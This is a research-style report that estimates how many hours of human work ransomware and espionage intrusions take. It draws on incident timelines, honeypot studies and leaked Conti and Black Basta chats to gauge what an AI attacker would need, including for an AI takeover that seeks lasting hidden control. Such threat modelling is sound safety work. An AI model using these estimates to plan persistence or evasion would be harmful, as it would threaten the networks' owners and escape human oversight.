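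Ordinary scripts are enough to cause this problem, but how much it matters for the 2025 figures depends on how much attackers were using AI, which the companies disagree about. Palo Alto Networks attributes the faster attacks to AI, which it saw attackers using to research victims, write deceptive emails, write scripts and carry out the attack itself. Sophos found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases that year, a fake video that the recipient promptly reported. It also says that such use is nearly impossible to prove, so one verified case is weak evidence that attackers rarely used it.

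Automation will also affect comparisons with later data. CrowdStrike's annual hunting reports used to count only hands-on-keyboard intrusions, but the 2026 edition also counts automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). If the intrusions in these reports appear to get faster from now on, part of the reason could be that the reports are counting more attacks with no human operator.

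### Fast cases and well-defended targets

The 20-hour average comes from datasets in which many victims were easy targets, so other ransomware attacks may take more than 20 hours of work. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigured systems or gaps in security coverage had materially helped the attackers in more than 90% of its cases. In 59% of Sophos' cases, the victim had not fully set up multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password to log in. About 29% involved unprotected systems.

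Large organisations can be attacked quickly. Unit 42's clients were large, and the fastest intruders needed only 72 minutes. But most of these clients apparently had weak defences in at least one place that mattered, so the result is little help in estimating how long an intruder would need against a target without such gaps.

Fast attackers may also have done much of their work in advance. Huntress looked at attacks in which ransomware activity began within eight hours of the intruder running remote-management software, and concluded that the attackers tended to already have passwords, information about the network and a plan. It added that some immediate attacks could involve bribery or an insider who knows the network. An intruder without those advantages would have to do the research after getting in, and would probably take longer.

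Better defences could make successful attacks shorter while increasing the work behind them. On a closely watched network, a crew that takes three days will often get caught, so most successful crews will be quick. They may achieve that speed by using more operators, preparing for weeks or trying repeatedly. If one operator spends 20 hours on each of five attempts and only the fifth succeeds, the time-to-ransom is 20 hours, although the operator has worked for 100 hours.

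The implications of the extra 80 hours for an AI attacker depend on whether the later attempts built on the earlier ones. If the fifth attempt succeeded by luck, a system that can stay coherent for 20 hours could simply try five times. If it succeeded because the operator had learned from the failures how the defenders respond, the system would also have to retain those lessons between attempts.

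## Reconstructing working hours from an incident timeline

Dwell time is only a loose upper bound on the hours worked in an intrusion. A timeline of the incident gives a better estimate, because it shows when the intruder acted. Investigators build these timelines from logs on the victim's machines, and some security companies publish theirs. An analyst can estimate working hours from a timeline as follows.

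1. List every timestamped action the intruder took inside the network.
2. Remove the events that software produced without an operator.
3. Group the remaining actions into sessions. A session is a run of operator actions with no gap longer than a stated threshold, such as 15 minutes.
4. Add up the sessions, with a small allowance for each, since the operator probably spent some time reading before the first action or after the last.
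5. Repeat the sum with stricter and looser assumptions to get a low and a high estimate.

### How the threshold changes the total

The threshold is based on a guess about what the operator was doing when the log shows no activity. During a 40-minute gap, they may have been reading a long list of machines or eating dinner.

Suppose a log shows operator actions at 20:00, 20:05, 20:12, 20:40, 20:50, 22:20, 22:30, 02:00 and 02:10. The table gives the total for three thresholds, with an allowance of 15 minutes per session.

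| Threshold | Sessions | Time from first to last action, summed | Total with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 42 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 15 minutes to two hours almost doubles the total, and would almost quadruple it without the allowance. The last two actions stay separate from the rest at every threshold in the table, because they come three and a half hours after the action before them.

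The effect is larger in a real case. Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) describes a five-day intrusion in July 2025 by Devman 2.0, a ransomware group. The account gives times for five events on the first day: a login at 10:56, password theft about an hour later, a move to a central server about three hours after the login, preparations for data theft at 18:08, and the theft itself at 21:08. With a 15-minute threshold, these are five separate sessions, which total 1 hour 15 minutes of work with the allowance. A two-hour threshold joins the first three events and raises the total to 3 hours 45 minutes. A five-hour threshold joins all five events and raises the total to nearly ten and a half hours.

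Even the middle figure would fall to 2 hours if the gap between the second and third events, given as "about" two hours, was a few minutes longer.

Estimates for typical ransomware attacks may be just as sensitive to the threshold. In the cases behind Huntress's 2025 threat report, attackers took an average of 18 actions over an average of almost 17 hours before launching the ransomware. If the actions were evenly spaced, they would come about once an hour. A 15-minute threshold would then give 18 sessions and 4.5 hours of work, while a two-hour threshold would give a single session of about 17 hours. Real actions come in bursts, so the working time in most attacks is probably between these two figures.

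A short threshold suits a full log, where a working operator leaves an entry every few minutes, but it works badly on a published account, which may mention only one event in a hundred. An analyst working from a published account should use at least two thresholds and give the total for each.

### Separating people from software

Most of what happens on an exposed machine is automatic. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) reports on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to be attacked. The honeypot received 12,224 connection attempts, and the median session lasted 3.6 seconds, which suggests that scripts were responsible.

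The researchers calculated that median after discarding every session longer than 9.5 seconds as an outlier. That is reasonable for studying scripts, but an analyst counting human work should do the opposite, since the long sessions are most likely to involve a person. The researchers say the outliers may indicate human activity.

How an intruder types is a better clue to whether a person is at work than how long the intrusion lasts. *Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007) examined 38 intrusions into a decoy system. The intruders made typing mistakes in 26 of them, and in another seven they entered several commands one character at a time, as a person does. The remaining five showed neither sign, but a person pasting in prepared commands could have produced those.

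Many attacks mix human work with unattended machine time. GoSecure (2024), a security company, described password-guessing attacks that came in blocks, each apparently working through a list of around 6,300 stolen credentials. Because the pauses between blocks were irregular, the company hypothesizes that a person had to start each one. If so, the analyst should count the time spent starting each block and any time spent reading the results as human work, and the hours of guessing as unattended machine time.

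### A small case

The working hours in the INC ransomware attack of December 2024, Huntress' example from the first section, are simple enough to estimate by hand. About 144 hours passed between the nine minutes of access on 22 December and the encryption.

Huntress gives no length for the final phase, in which the attacker stole passwords, had a first attempt at encryption blocked and tried to disable the antivirus software. It could have been very short, since less than 20 minutes passed between the first alerts and signs of encryption in Huntress' *ReadText34 Ransomware Incident*. If the final phase also took 20 minutes, adding the nine minutes on 22 December gives a total of about half an hour, an active share of 0.3%. If it took a full eight-hour day, the total would be a little over eight hours, or about 6%.

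The estimates differ by a factor of 17, but in both, at least 94% of the elapsed time involved no hands-on-keyboard work. An earlier attack by the same gang began similarly. Tech Newsday's *How the fledgling INC ransomware gang struck one victim* (2023) reports that the attackers logged in briefly, and that someone used valid credentials to enter the same server again about four and a half hours later.

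### The Lunar Spider intrusion

The DFIR Report, a project that publishes technical reconstructions of real intrusions, describes a longer case in much more detail in *From a Single Click* (2025). The intrusion began in May 2024, when a user opened a malicious file disguised as a tax form. The file was linked to Lunar Spider, a criminal group known for gaining initial access to networks. The defenders removed the intruders after nearly two months, during which nobody launched ransomware.

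The account describes operator activity on seven days. It gives few clock times, so most of the hours can only be bounded. The low estimate in the table allows 15 minutes for each separate burst of activity. The other estimate joins bursts up to two hours apart into sessions and adds 15 minutes to each session.

| Day | Operator activity | Low estimate | With two-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
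| 1 | Remote session opens about six hours in; first command about an hour later | 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
| 3 | Finds a file containing an administrator's password | 15 min | 15 min |
| 4 | Explores and spreads; pauses for about five hours; tries to spread further and explores again | 1 h 15 min | 3 h 15 min |
| 5 | Enters two more servers; returns about 12 hours later to replace a hidden program | 30 min | 30 min |
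| 20 | Sets up the data theft | 15 min | 15 min |
| 26 | Collects passwords from a backup server | 15 min | 15 min |
| 28 | Scans the network | 15 min | 15 min |
| **Total** | | **3 h** | **6 h** |

Day four is the only day with enough detail to time properly. The intruders began spreading about an hour after they had explored the network. About six hours later, including the five-hour pause, they tried to break into a second central server. That failed, and about 45 minutes later they began exploring again. Without the pause, these stretches total about 2 hours 45 minutes, or 3 hours 15 minutes with the allowance for two sessions.

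Both totals could be far too low, because a single mention in the account may stand for hours of work. Assuming eight hours of work on each of the seven active days gives a high estimate of 56 hours. But the Devman intruders' activity on their first day was spread over more than ten hours, so the only strict limit for one operator is 24 hours a day, or 168 hours in total.

If "nearly two months" means about 60 days, or 1,440 hours, the active share is 0.2% on the low estimate, 0.4% with the two-hour threshold and 4% on the high estimate. Even if one person had worked around the clock on all seven days, the share would be 12%.

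Here too, the estimate depends on the end point. The last operator activity in the account was on day 28, and the intruders then kept their access for about another month. If the analyst measures only to the end of day 28, the high estimate doubles to about 8%.

#### What to leave out

Several hours of activity in this case do not belong in the total. About an hour after the break-in, a set of standard queries about the network ran on the first machine. The DFIR Report attributes them to the intruder in its summary, but the same queries appear in text its analysts recovered from the malware, so the malware probably ran them automatically.

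On day four the intruders also installed a program that tried to contact their server every 250 seconds, or about 346 times a day. An analyst who mistook those contacts for operator actions would find no gap longer than 15 minutes while the program ran, and could count more than 50 days as a single session.

Copying the stolen files on day 20 took 9 hours 46 minutes, but most of the visible human work happened in the few minutes before the transfer started. The intruders mistyped the name of a drive, then used the wrong username, and replaced their settings file three minutes after creating it. The transfer did not need anyone at the keyboard once it was running, and counting it as hands-on work would raise the low estimate from 3 hours to almost 13.

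#### The gaps

The longest gap between two active days was 15 days, from day 5 to day 20. The intruders next returned on day 26 and made their last visit on day 28. With the two-hour threshold, the work falls into nine sessions, the longest about two hours, so the intruders had to resume their work eight times.

The account doesn't explain the gaps. The attackers may have been busy with other victims or waiting for a buyer. Police may also have disrupted their work, since an international operation at the end of May 2024 took down several criminal networks of infected machines, including the one behind some of the malware in this intrusion.

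### More work or longer gaps?

A 29-day intrusion in August 2023 followed a different pattern. The DFIR Report's *From IcedID to Dagon Locker Ransomware in 29 Days* describes about 30 quiet hours after the break-in, then activity every day from the second to the eighth. The attackers explored the network, stole data, studied the systems that ran the victim's virtual machines and read documents containing passwords. They came back three days later, returned repeatedly over the "next several days", and were active again on days 28 and 29. They deployed the ransomware 684 hours after the break-in.

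The attackers were active on ten days named in the account and on "several" more. "Several" must mean at least two and could mean as many as 16, so the total is between 12 and 26 days. At eight hours a day, 26 days gives a high estimate of 208 hours, or 30% of the elapsed time. Allowing 15 minutes for each separate burst of activity in the account gives about four hours, which is certainly too low, since the attackers seem to have been busy for several hours on the second day alone.

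Some of that activity was probably unattended. The attackers copied data and deployed the ransomware with their own script, which sent progress updates to a messaging app. An operator could start a long task, leave and come back when a message arrived. Data theft that continued into the third day therefore doesn't mean that someone worked through the night.

The estimates of hours worked per day are too uncertain to compare the two long cases, but the counts of active days are more reliable. If a typical active day involved the same amount of work in both cases, the Dagon Locker attackers did between 1.7 and 3.7 times as much work as the Lunar Spider attackers, in less than half the elapsed time.

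For comparison, The DFIR Report's *Ryuk's Return* (2020) describes an intrusion in which the Ryuk ransomware gang took 29 hours to get from a malicious link in an email to encrypting the whole network. The malware gathered information within minutes, then stayed relatively quiet until the next day. The attackers began to spread through the network about 28 hours after the break-in, and the ransomware took one minute to run on the first server. The second day's work, from exploring the network to the end of the attack, took a little over three hours.

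Allowing up to an hour for possible human work on the first day brings the total to 3 to 4 hours, or 10% to 14% of the elapsed time. The gang's later attacks suggest this is about right. The DFIR Report recorded one Ryuk case in October 2020 that took five hours and another in November that took two. The 29-hour case seems to have involved a similar amount of work, with a gap of most of a day in the middle.

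| Case | Elapsed time | Days with operator activity | Estimated hands-on-keyboard hours | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryuk, 2020 | 29 hours | 2 | 3–4 | 10–14% |
| INC, 2024 | 144 hours | 2 | 0.5–8 | 0.3–6% |
| Dagon Locker, 2023 | 684 hours | 12–26 | 4–208 | 0.6–30% |
| Lunar Spider, 2024 | about 1,440 hours | 7 | 3–56 | 0.2–4% |

The Lunar Spider intrusion lasted about 50 times as long as the Ryuk attack. It took at most 19 times as much work by the high estimate, and only about twice as much by the two-hour threshold, so most of the extra time was gaps in activity. The Dagon Locker case also had long gaps, but it almost certainly involved much more work than the Ryuk attack. Even at two hours per active day, the attackers would have worked 24 to 52 hours.

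How long an intrusion lasts is therefore a poor measure of the work involved, even among intrusions of a month or more. The number of active days is a better measure, and published accounts often give enough detail to count them. Shorter attacks also have pauses. The DFIR Report's *From ScreenConnect to Hive Ransomware in 61 hours* (2023) describes one in which activity repeatedly stopped for a few hours.

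These cases are not a representative sample. The DFIR Report chooses which intrusions to publish, and SecurityWeek's *Anatomy of Ryuk Attack* reports that the project observed the Ryuk attack through its honeypots, which are decoy networks. A decoy may be smaller than a real company's network and contain less worth stealing, so an attack that took three hours there could take longer on a real network.

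### Recordings of attackers at work

A video of the attacker's screen avoids much of the guesswork about gaps in the timeline. GoSecure ran decoy Windows machines for three years and collected 100 hours of video. Anyone on the internet could try to control the machines by remote desktop, which shows a distant computer's screen and lets the user operate its mouse and keyboard. *I Watched You Roll the Die* (Bilodeau and Bergeron, 2023) counts 2,390 recorded sessions, of which 455 had any content and 339 were of interest, and identifies 95 unrelated attackers.

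The researchers' slides don't give session lengths, but the totals allow a rough estimate. Dividing the 100 hours of video by all 2,390 sessions gives an average of two and a half minutes. The average would be 13 minutes if all the video came from the 455 sessions with content, and just under 18 minutes if it all came from the 339 of interest. The 95 attackers would average slightly more than an hour of video each.

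Recording lengths varied widely around these averages. Some recordings lasted only a couple of seconds, according to an article that Malwarebytes reprinted, so others must have been much longer than the average. The median and the lengths of the longest sessions would be more informative.

Short visits are common in the recordings, so 15 minutes per burst is a plausible allowance. The recordings are much weaker evidence of how long an operator works once an intrusion is well under way. GoSecure calls the recorded attackers opportunistic. Some only looked around, perhaps to assess the machine for somebody else. Others installed software to earn money from the machine, and a few watched pornography. The Dagon Locker attackers spent days exploring a company, so they had more reason to stay at the keyboard.

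Other decoys provide even less evidence on long sessions. *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021) measured 230 attacks on three versions of a decoy system, but the recording software cut sessions off at around 15 minutes. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how long the attackers would have kept working.

Real ransomware sessions can be shorter still. In TrustedSec's *Adventures of an RDP Honeypot Part Two*, an attacker logged in to a decoy desktop, ran the first command a little over three minutes later and began encrypting files about a minute after that. The logs didn't record how the attacker's files reached the machine, so even this five-minute timeline was missing part of the attack.

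### Errors in both directions

Missing logs make estimates of working hours too low. In the ReadText34 incident, Huntress could examine only one machine thoroughly because the victim hadn't installed its software everywhere. The Lunar Spider intruders deleted more than half the files and tools they downloaded to the victim's machines. Airbus Protect could not determine how the Devman attackers got their first password.

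In the Lunar Spider case, this error would have to be large to change the conclusion. If the intruders had worked eight hours on each of five more days without leaving a trace, the high estimate would rise from 56 hours to 96, still less than 7% of the elapsed time. A missing burst on a day already counted as active doesn't change the high estimate unless the operator worked more than eight hours that day.

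Reading also leaves few traces. An operator who opens a document on a remote desktop and studies it for 40 minutes may produce one log entry at the start and another at the end. With a 15-minute threshold, most of those 40 minutes are left out of the total. This undercount matters most in cases like Dagon Locker, where the attackers spent several days reviewing information through the victim's own administrative tools.

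Work outside the victim's network is harder to reconstruct, because even complete logs from that network would not show it. Huntress got a rare view of such work in 2025, when an attacker installed Huntress's monitoring software on their own computer. Huntress recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents. iTnews' *Security firm strikes telemetry jackpot as cybercrim self-monitors* reports that the attacker used AI to research targets, searched for techniques and translated websites in languages they didn't know.

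According to CPO Magazine's *Inside a Threat Actor's Typical Day*, Huntress removed the software 84 minutes after the attacker installed it. Much of what the company learned came from the browser history rather than live observation. The case gives some idea of what off-network work involves, but it doesn't support a ratio of off-network hours to hours in the network, so an analyst should estimate the two separately.

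A timeline also may not show how many people were working, because two operators who use the same stolen account at the same time look like one busy operator. This doesn't affect the active share, but it makes the estimate of person-hours too low. If two people worked for all 56 hours in the high estimate for the Lunar Spider intrusion, the total would be 112 person-hours.

Overestimates come mainly from software. Automatic queries, regular contacts with the attackers' server and long transfers can all look like human work, and any of them can make two sessions hours apart look like one. In the Devman timeline, the 21:08 entry may record an automatic transfer of data out of the network. If so, the estimate for that day falls by 15 minutes with a two-hour threshold or by three hours with a five-hour one.

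METR's scale measures a task by the time a skilled person would need, so even correctly counted hours can overstate the task's length. The Lunar Spider intruders struggled to open their own exploration results because they had set the wrong file permissions, and they tried one failed method eight times with different usernames. Airbus Protect judged the Devman operator to have low to medium technical skill, and the operator's every attempt to run one of the tools failed because it was set up incorrectly. An expert might have done the same work in noticeably fewer hours.

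## What leaked ransomware-group records say about labour

Ransomware groups' internal records cover some of the work that victims' logs miss, and can show how many other victims a group was attacking at the same time. Disgruntled members, rivals and researchers have been publishing these records since 2021.

### The leaks and what they leave out

In August 2021 an affiliate of Conti posted the group's training materials on a Russian-language criminal forum. *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, suggests the affiliate did this because Conti had promised affiliates $1,500 a month and was slow to pay. The materials overlap at least partly with 16 procedures, from reconnaissance to data theft, that one of Conti's hacking teams kept in a chat channel.

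A playbook like this lists the steps in order but rarely includes how long they take, because the same step may take ten minutes on one network and three days on another. It does suggest that Conti thought much of the work was routine enough to teach from a manual.

Chats are more useful for measuring labour because every message is timestamped. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published the group's internal messages. In *When the hackers get hacked*, Keijzer counted almost 169,000 messages from 465 users, dated between June 2020 and March 2022. The leak has no messages from 17 November 2020 until at least 18 January 2021, or from two separate days in February 2021.

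Message counts are a poor measure of how hard the group was working. By Keijzer's counts, members sent about 730 messages a day in the 2020 part of the leak and only about 150 a day in the later part. Yet Conti published data from 173 victims in 2020 and 530 in 2021, according to Group-IB's *The Conti Enterprise*. KELA found that most technical conversations, including those about attacks on specific companies, had moved to a different chat service towards 2021. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) counts another 88,110 posts on that service. Someone who had only the first set of messages might wrongly conclude that Conti was less active in 2021.

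Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) notes that managers demanded reports from their staff. These reports might have shown how people spent their time, but most are unreadable because staff sent them encrypted or through private note-sharing services.

The Black Basta leak of February 2025 is about as large. Former Conti members founded Black Basta in 2022, and the leak contains 196,045 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, according to Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak*. Several core members stopped writing in June 2024 with no sign of a dispute. Flare thinks the group may have dismissed them, they may have moved to another channel, or part of the data may be missing.

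Later leaks contain less about labour. Data leaked from LockBit, another large ransomware group, in May 2025 included more than 4,000 records of negotiations with over 130 victims, according to *ハッカー集団の内部情報が漏洩､4000件超のランサムウェア"身代金交渉記録"が示す｢支払いの現実｣と狙われた組織に共通する弱点*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. Even at ten minutes each, the roughly 31 records per victim would represent only about five hours of work, all of it after the intrusion.

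*Ransomware Turf War as 0APT and KryBit Groups Trade Blows* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that two smaller groups, 0APT and KryBit, leaked each other's operational data in April 2026. A leak from The Gentlemen, one of the most active groups of 2026, may be more useful for reconstructing intrusions. LeMagIT's *Ransomware : dans les coulisses de TheGentlemen* describes about 50 megabytes of internal chats going back to November 2025. The leak is very incomplete, but several of its chat rooms seem to cover one attack each, and they give valuable information about the order and timing of events.

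### When the groups work

Conti put its employees on staggered five-day weeks so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or answer a victim, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A group organised this way can respond at any hour even if none of its members is unusually persistent.

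In practice, some people worked more than 40 hours a week. Many employees complained in the chats about working for days without sleep or breaks while managers ignored their requests for time off. Most of them earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month.

The evidence on weekends conflicts. ReliaQuest's *Five things we learned from the Conti chat logs* found that Conti's members sent a fifth as many messages at the weekend as they typically did during the week. If that compares one weekend day with one weekday, Saturday and Sunday together account for about 7% of messages. Group-IB concluded that Conti worked an average of 14 hours a day, including weekends, and stopped only for the New Year holidays.

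ReliaQuest and Group-IB were probably measuring different people. ReliaQuest counted messages from everyone on the chat server, and Conti's employees were mostly coders and testers. Group-IB published its figures on Conti's working hours as part of a study of the group's attacks. Check Point Research found that the hackers had less freedom than other staff. They were used to being constantly on call, and one celebrated getting a whole weekend off. Managers expected them to be available even at New Year, when other employees were in practice on paid holiday. The quiet weekends in the chats are therefore poor evidence that intrusions stopped at weekends, and they don't contradict Sophos' finding that off-hours ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly across the week.

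Conti's working hours, as reported by Group-IB, hint that attackers choose to strike at night and don't just live in a different time zone. Conti started work at around noon Moscow time, and its activity declined only after 9pm. In winter that is 4am to 1pm in New York, so five of the nine hours fall within a New York victim's business day. If attackers launched at random times during that shift, 44% of their attacks on a New York company would fall outside business hours, half the 88.1% that Sophos found. The comparison is only suggestive, because in California the same shift runs from 1am to 10am, and 78% of it is outside business hours. Conti had also broken up before the period Sophos studied.

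*Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) found that the group's members kept more conventional hours, sending messages mainly between about 8am and 7pm, Monday to Friday. The number of messages fell sharply from the end of December until mid-January. Flare reports that almost all activity stopped at times in January and June 2024, and interprets these breaks as organised holidays. A long gap in an intrusion may therefore be due to the attackers' holidays rather than to stealth or the victim's defences.

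Silence in the chats doesn't always mean that nobody was working. Black Basta's core staff worked from at least two offices, where they could talk without leaving a record. The leader supervised them so closely that they often asked his permission to leave their computers for a few minutes.

### Who keeps track when the work changes hands

A Conti attack passed through several teams. In KELA's account, hackers broke into the network, stole data and deployed the ransomware. Researchers then collected information about the company and went through the stolen files, partly to decide how much to demand. Negotiators dealt with the victim, and other staff helped with decryption if the victim paid.

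One case shows how long this work can continue after the intrusion. On 12 December 2021 two members agreed to demand $800,000 from a heating and ventilation company. By 20 December the company had agreed to pay $500,000. In January a different member was dealing with the company's trouble decrypting its files. Neither dwell time nor time-to-ransom would include any of this negotiation or decryption work.

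Some Conti staff did not know what they were working on. Check Point Research describes a developer who probably wrote part of the malware Conti used to get into networks, but who apparently had no idea what his software did. A colleague told him it was for analysing advertisements. Conti's leader said elsewhere that a coder might build one module without understanding the whole project. Such people contributed many hours to Conti's attacks without having to know the goal or the plan.

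Managers had to know much more than other members. Gray and colleagues ranked Conti's members by how many others they exchanged messages with, and the top five were all managers. ReliaQuest found that the most active tenth of users sent 80% of the messages. Black Basta was even more centralised. Its leader sent 83,450 messages, about 43% of the total, and took part in almost every conversation over 376 days.

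Members could also learn from written records. The Gentlemen's chat rooms for individual attacks would let a member who joined late read what had already happened, and Conti's written procedures meant a new hacker did not have to learn everything from colleagues.

These arrangements often failed. One Conti negotiator could not produce files that a victim asked to see, because the hackers had not downloaded everything on the list that the victim later saw. KrebsOnSecurity found that messages about overdue bills for servers and domain names appeared several times a week. The group had to pay these bills to keep even idle access. In September 2020 an employee told the leader that someone had forgotten to pay for a domain and that the group had probably lost control of infected machines as a result.

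Losing a manager was more disruptive. Conti's leader went silent in mid-January 2022, and the group then had repeated problems paying salaries. A few days before the leak, a member told everyone to take two to three months off, citing publicity and the bosses' absence. Black Basta's members also sent fewer messages after police detained their leader in June 2024, although Yoshikawa and colleagues think summer holidays or a move to another platform could explain the drop.

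Splitting up an operation therefore leaves each operator with less to remember, but someone still has to keep the parts consistent. For an AI attacker made up of several systems, the manager's role might be the hardest to fill. Whether AI systems can use written notes as memory is a separate question.

However, the managers' long service doesn't show that any single victim required continuous attention for that long. Black Basta's leader kept a business running for a year, with dozens of victims at different stages. A group could keep the same manager for a year and still attack each network in a few days.

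Sometimes two people split the work of a single session. Documents that appeared online in October 2026 purportedly come from Luna Moth, an extortion group that persuades employees over the phone to let it control their computers. If the documents are authentic, one member keeps the employee talking while another operates the computer, and the two coordinate by group chat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*. The caller's time would then add to person-hours but not to the active share.

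### From a group's workforce to hours per network

Group records also allow an estimate that doesn't depend on any victim's logs:

person-hours per network = operators × hours each worked on intrusions ÷ all networks they worked on

Suppose a group has 20 operators who each spend 2,000 hours a year on intrusions, and they work on 400 networks. The total is 40,000 hours, or 100 hours per network.

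The count of 400 networks has to include failed intrusions. If only 100 of those networks produced a published victim, an analyst who divided the total hours by published victims would get 400 hours instead of 100. The 400-hour figure is the average labour per published victim, which matters for the group's costs. The 100-hour figure is a better measure of how much work an operator, or an AI system, has to do in one network.

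#### Conti in 2021

Conti's payroll is a bad starting point for estimating how much labour an intrusion takes. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the group had 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July, while KELA says it had more than 100 that month. Most of the 62 employees on 18 July were coders and testers, who did not break into networks.

The hackers used a separate chat server, where Gray and colleagues found 54 aliases. If each alias was one person working 2,000 hours a year on intrusions, they worked 108,000 hours that year. Dividing by the 530 victims Conti published in 2021 gives about 204 hours per victim.

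That divisor is too small, because Conti usually did not list victims who paid quickly. KELA found almost 100 victims in the chats, and Conti had never listed about half of them. If Conti left out about half of all its victims, it had about 1,060 in 2021, and the estimate falls to 102 hours. Counting failed intrusions would lower it further, but the leaks do not give a failure rate.

#### Black Basta from 2023 to 2024

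Yoshikawa and colleagues list a role for nearly all of Black Basta's 49 accounts and the number of days each was active. Fourteen of the accounts had roles that involved victims' networks, such as breaking in, scanning, managing infected machines or deploying ransomware. Their active days add up to 2,503. Assuming five eight-hour days a week, that is about 14,300 hours of work.

Black Basta listed about 580 victims over its 34 months of activity. If it listed them at a steady rate, it listed about 210 during the period the chats cover, which gives 68 hours per listed victim. If KELA's finding about Conti's unlisted victims also holds for Black Basta, the estimate halves to 34 hours.

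| Person-hours per network | Listed victims only | With an equal number of unlisted victims | If half of all networks also came to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti, 2021 | 204 | 102 | 51 |
| Black Basta, 2023–24 | 68 | 34 | 17 |

The failure rate in the last column is invented, and is there only to show how much it matters.

#### How far the estimates could be wrong

The largest omission is probably affiliates' labour. Both groups worked with affiliates, and the totals include the affiliates' victims but may not include their work. Flare says that Black Basta's affiliates often had their own teams, including people who were not in the chat. Missing data could also make the estimates too low. Seven of the 14 Black Basta accounts were active for between 264 and 277 days. If all seven people worked for the full period, the total rises from 14,300 hours to about 18,500, and the middle estimate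 rises from 34 hours per network to 44.

Other errors make the estimates too high. The 54 Conti aliases may include people who had left by 2021 or who used more than one name. For example, Keijzer counts one Conti negotiator as active for only 49 days, until December 2021, but KELA found the same person working under another alias in February 2022. The estimates also assume that operators spent their entire working week on intrusions, with no time for meetings, training or waiting for instructions.

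One of Conti's campaigns provides a partial check on the figure of 102 hours per company. Group-IB found that Conti compromised more than 40 companies between 17 November and 20 December 2021. An operator working 14 hours a day for those 34 days would have worked 476 hours, or at most 12 per company. To reach 102 hours per company, Conti would have needed eight or nine people working on the campaign at any moment. That is possible for a group with 54 aliases on its hackers' server, but Conti probably had other victims that month.

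The attacks in the same campaign overlapped. The fastest of the 40 took three days, so together they took at least 120 days. If they all fell within the 34 days, Conti was attacking an average of at least 3.5 networks at once. An operator who disappeared from one victim's logs may have been working on another victim's network.

This method undercounts labour for groups that rely heavily on affiliates. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (2026) reports at least 332 published victims since mid-2025. The administrator builds the ransomware, manages the payments and takes 10% of each ransom, while the affiliates who carry out the attacks keep the other 90%. Dividing the core members' hours by 332 would miss most of the work inside victims' networks.

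#### Work outside the network

The Black Basta accounts also give a rough idea of how much off-network work supports an intrusion. The 49 accounts were active for a combined 8,471 days. If everyone worked similar hours, then for each hour worked by someone in an intrusion role, managers, coders, password crackers, negotiators and others worked about 2.4 hours.

The ratio depends on how the analyst classifies people. Yoshikawa and colleagues say the group's second most active member was responsible for deceptive emails, but Flare calls the same person a senior hacker. Moving that account into the intrusion group lowers the ratio to about 1.9.

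Much of this work serves many victims at once. One Conti employee told a recruit that testers had to recheck the group's malware about every four hours, because Microsoft updated its antivirus software that often. The group had to do this whether it was attacking one company or 30. An AI attacker that rented its tools could avoid most of this work. One that built and maintained everything itself would have to do all of it, but it wouldn't have to repeat the work for each victim.

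#### Comparison with other estimates

As expected, these estimates are higher than most of the low estimates from victims' logs, which were between half an hour and four hours per intrusion. Logs miss some of the work, so they are more likely to give too low a figure. A group's total working hours include time when people were at work but not advancing any intrusion, so for groups that did most of their own hacking, the group records are more likely to give too high a figure.

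The person who claimed responsibility for the 2015 breach of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments, said the work took about 100 hours. This is close to the middle estimate for Conti, but the match is weak evidence for either number. The Hacking Team figure is one person's unverified claim, and someone boasting about a breach has a reason to make it sound quick. The intruder also aimed to expose the company rather than extort it. If the claim is roughly right, though, one person working alone did in two and a half weeks' worth of full-time work what might have taken several specialists at a ransomware group.

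## Espionage and sabotage campaigns that last months or years

Ransomware crews want to get paid and leave, so their intrusions are a poor model for an AI takeover, in which a system gains lasting control over important computers. Such a system might have to stay hidden for a long time or prepare an attack that has to work the first time, as spies and saboteurs already do. Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions is 122 days, much longer than for ransomware, but that figure doesn't measure how much more work the spies do.

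Campaigns can last months or years for at least three reasons. Some intruders keep access in case they need it later, some collect new information as it appears, and some need the time to prepare difficult sabotage. Keeping access should take little work, collecting information should take a steady amount, and preparing sabotage may take a great deal.

### Keeping access for a crisis

CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners describe Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They assess that it wants access to the networks of US critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt or destroy services in a major crisis or conflict.

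CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory with the NSA and the FBI, reports that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Once the intruders had working accounts, they did little apart from exploring the network, but they returned to the same organisations over several years to check and sometimes improve their access. They copied one victim's password database twice in nine months, probably because passwords change and an old copy goes out of date.

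Five years is about 43,800 hours. An operator who spent one eight-hour day a month on a victim would work 480 hours in that time, or 1.1% of it. At two hours a month, the total would be 120 hours, or about 0.3%. Both rates are guesses, but even an operator who worked much more often would be inactive on the network nearly all the time.

In some cases the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's normal working hours, when a login would look suspicious. Ransomware crews mostly work outside those hours. An intruder who kept to the 50 business hours a week in Sophos' definition could be active at most 30% of the time.

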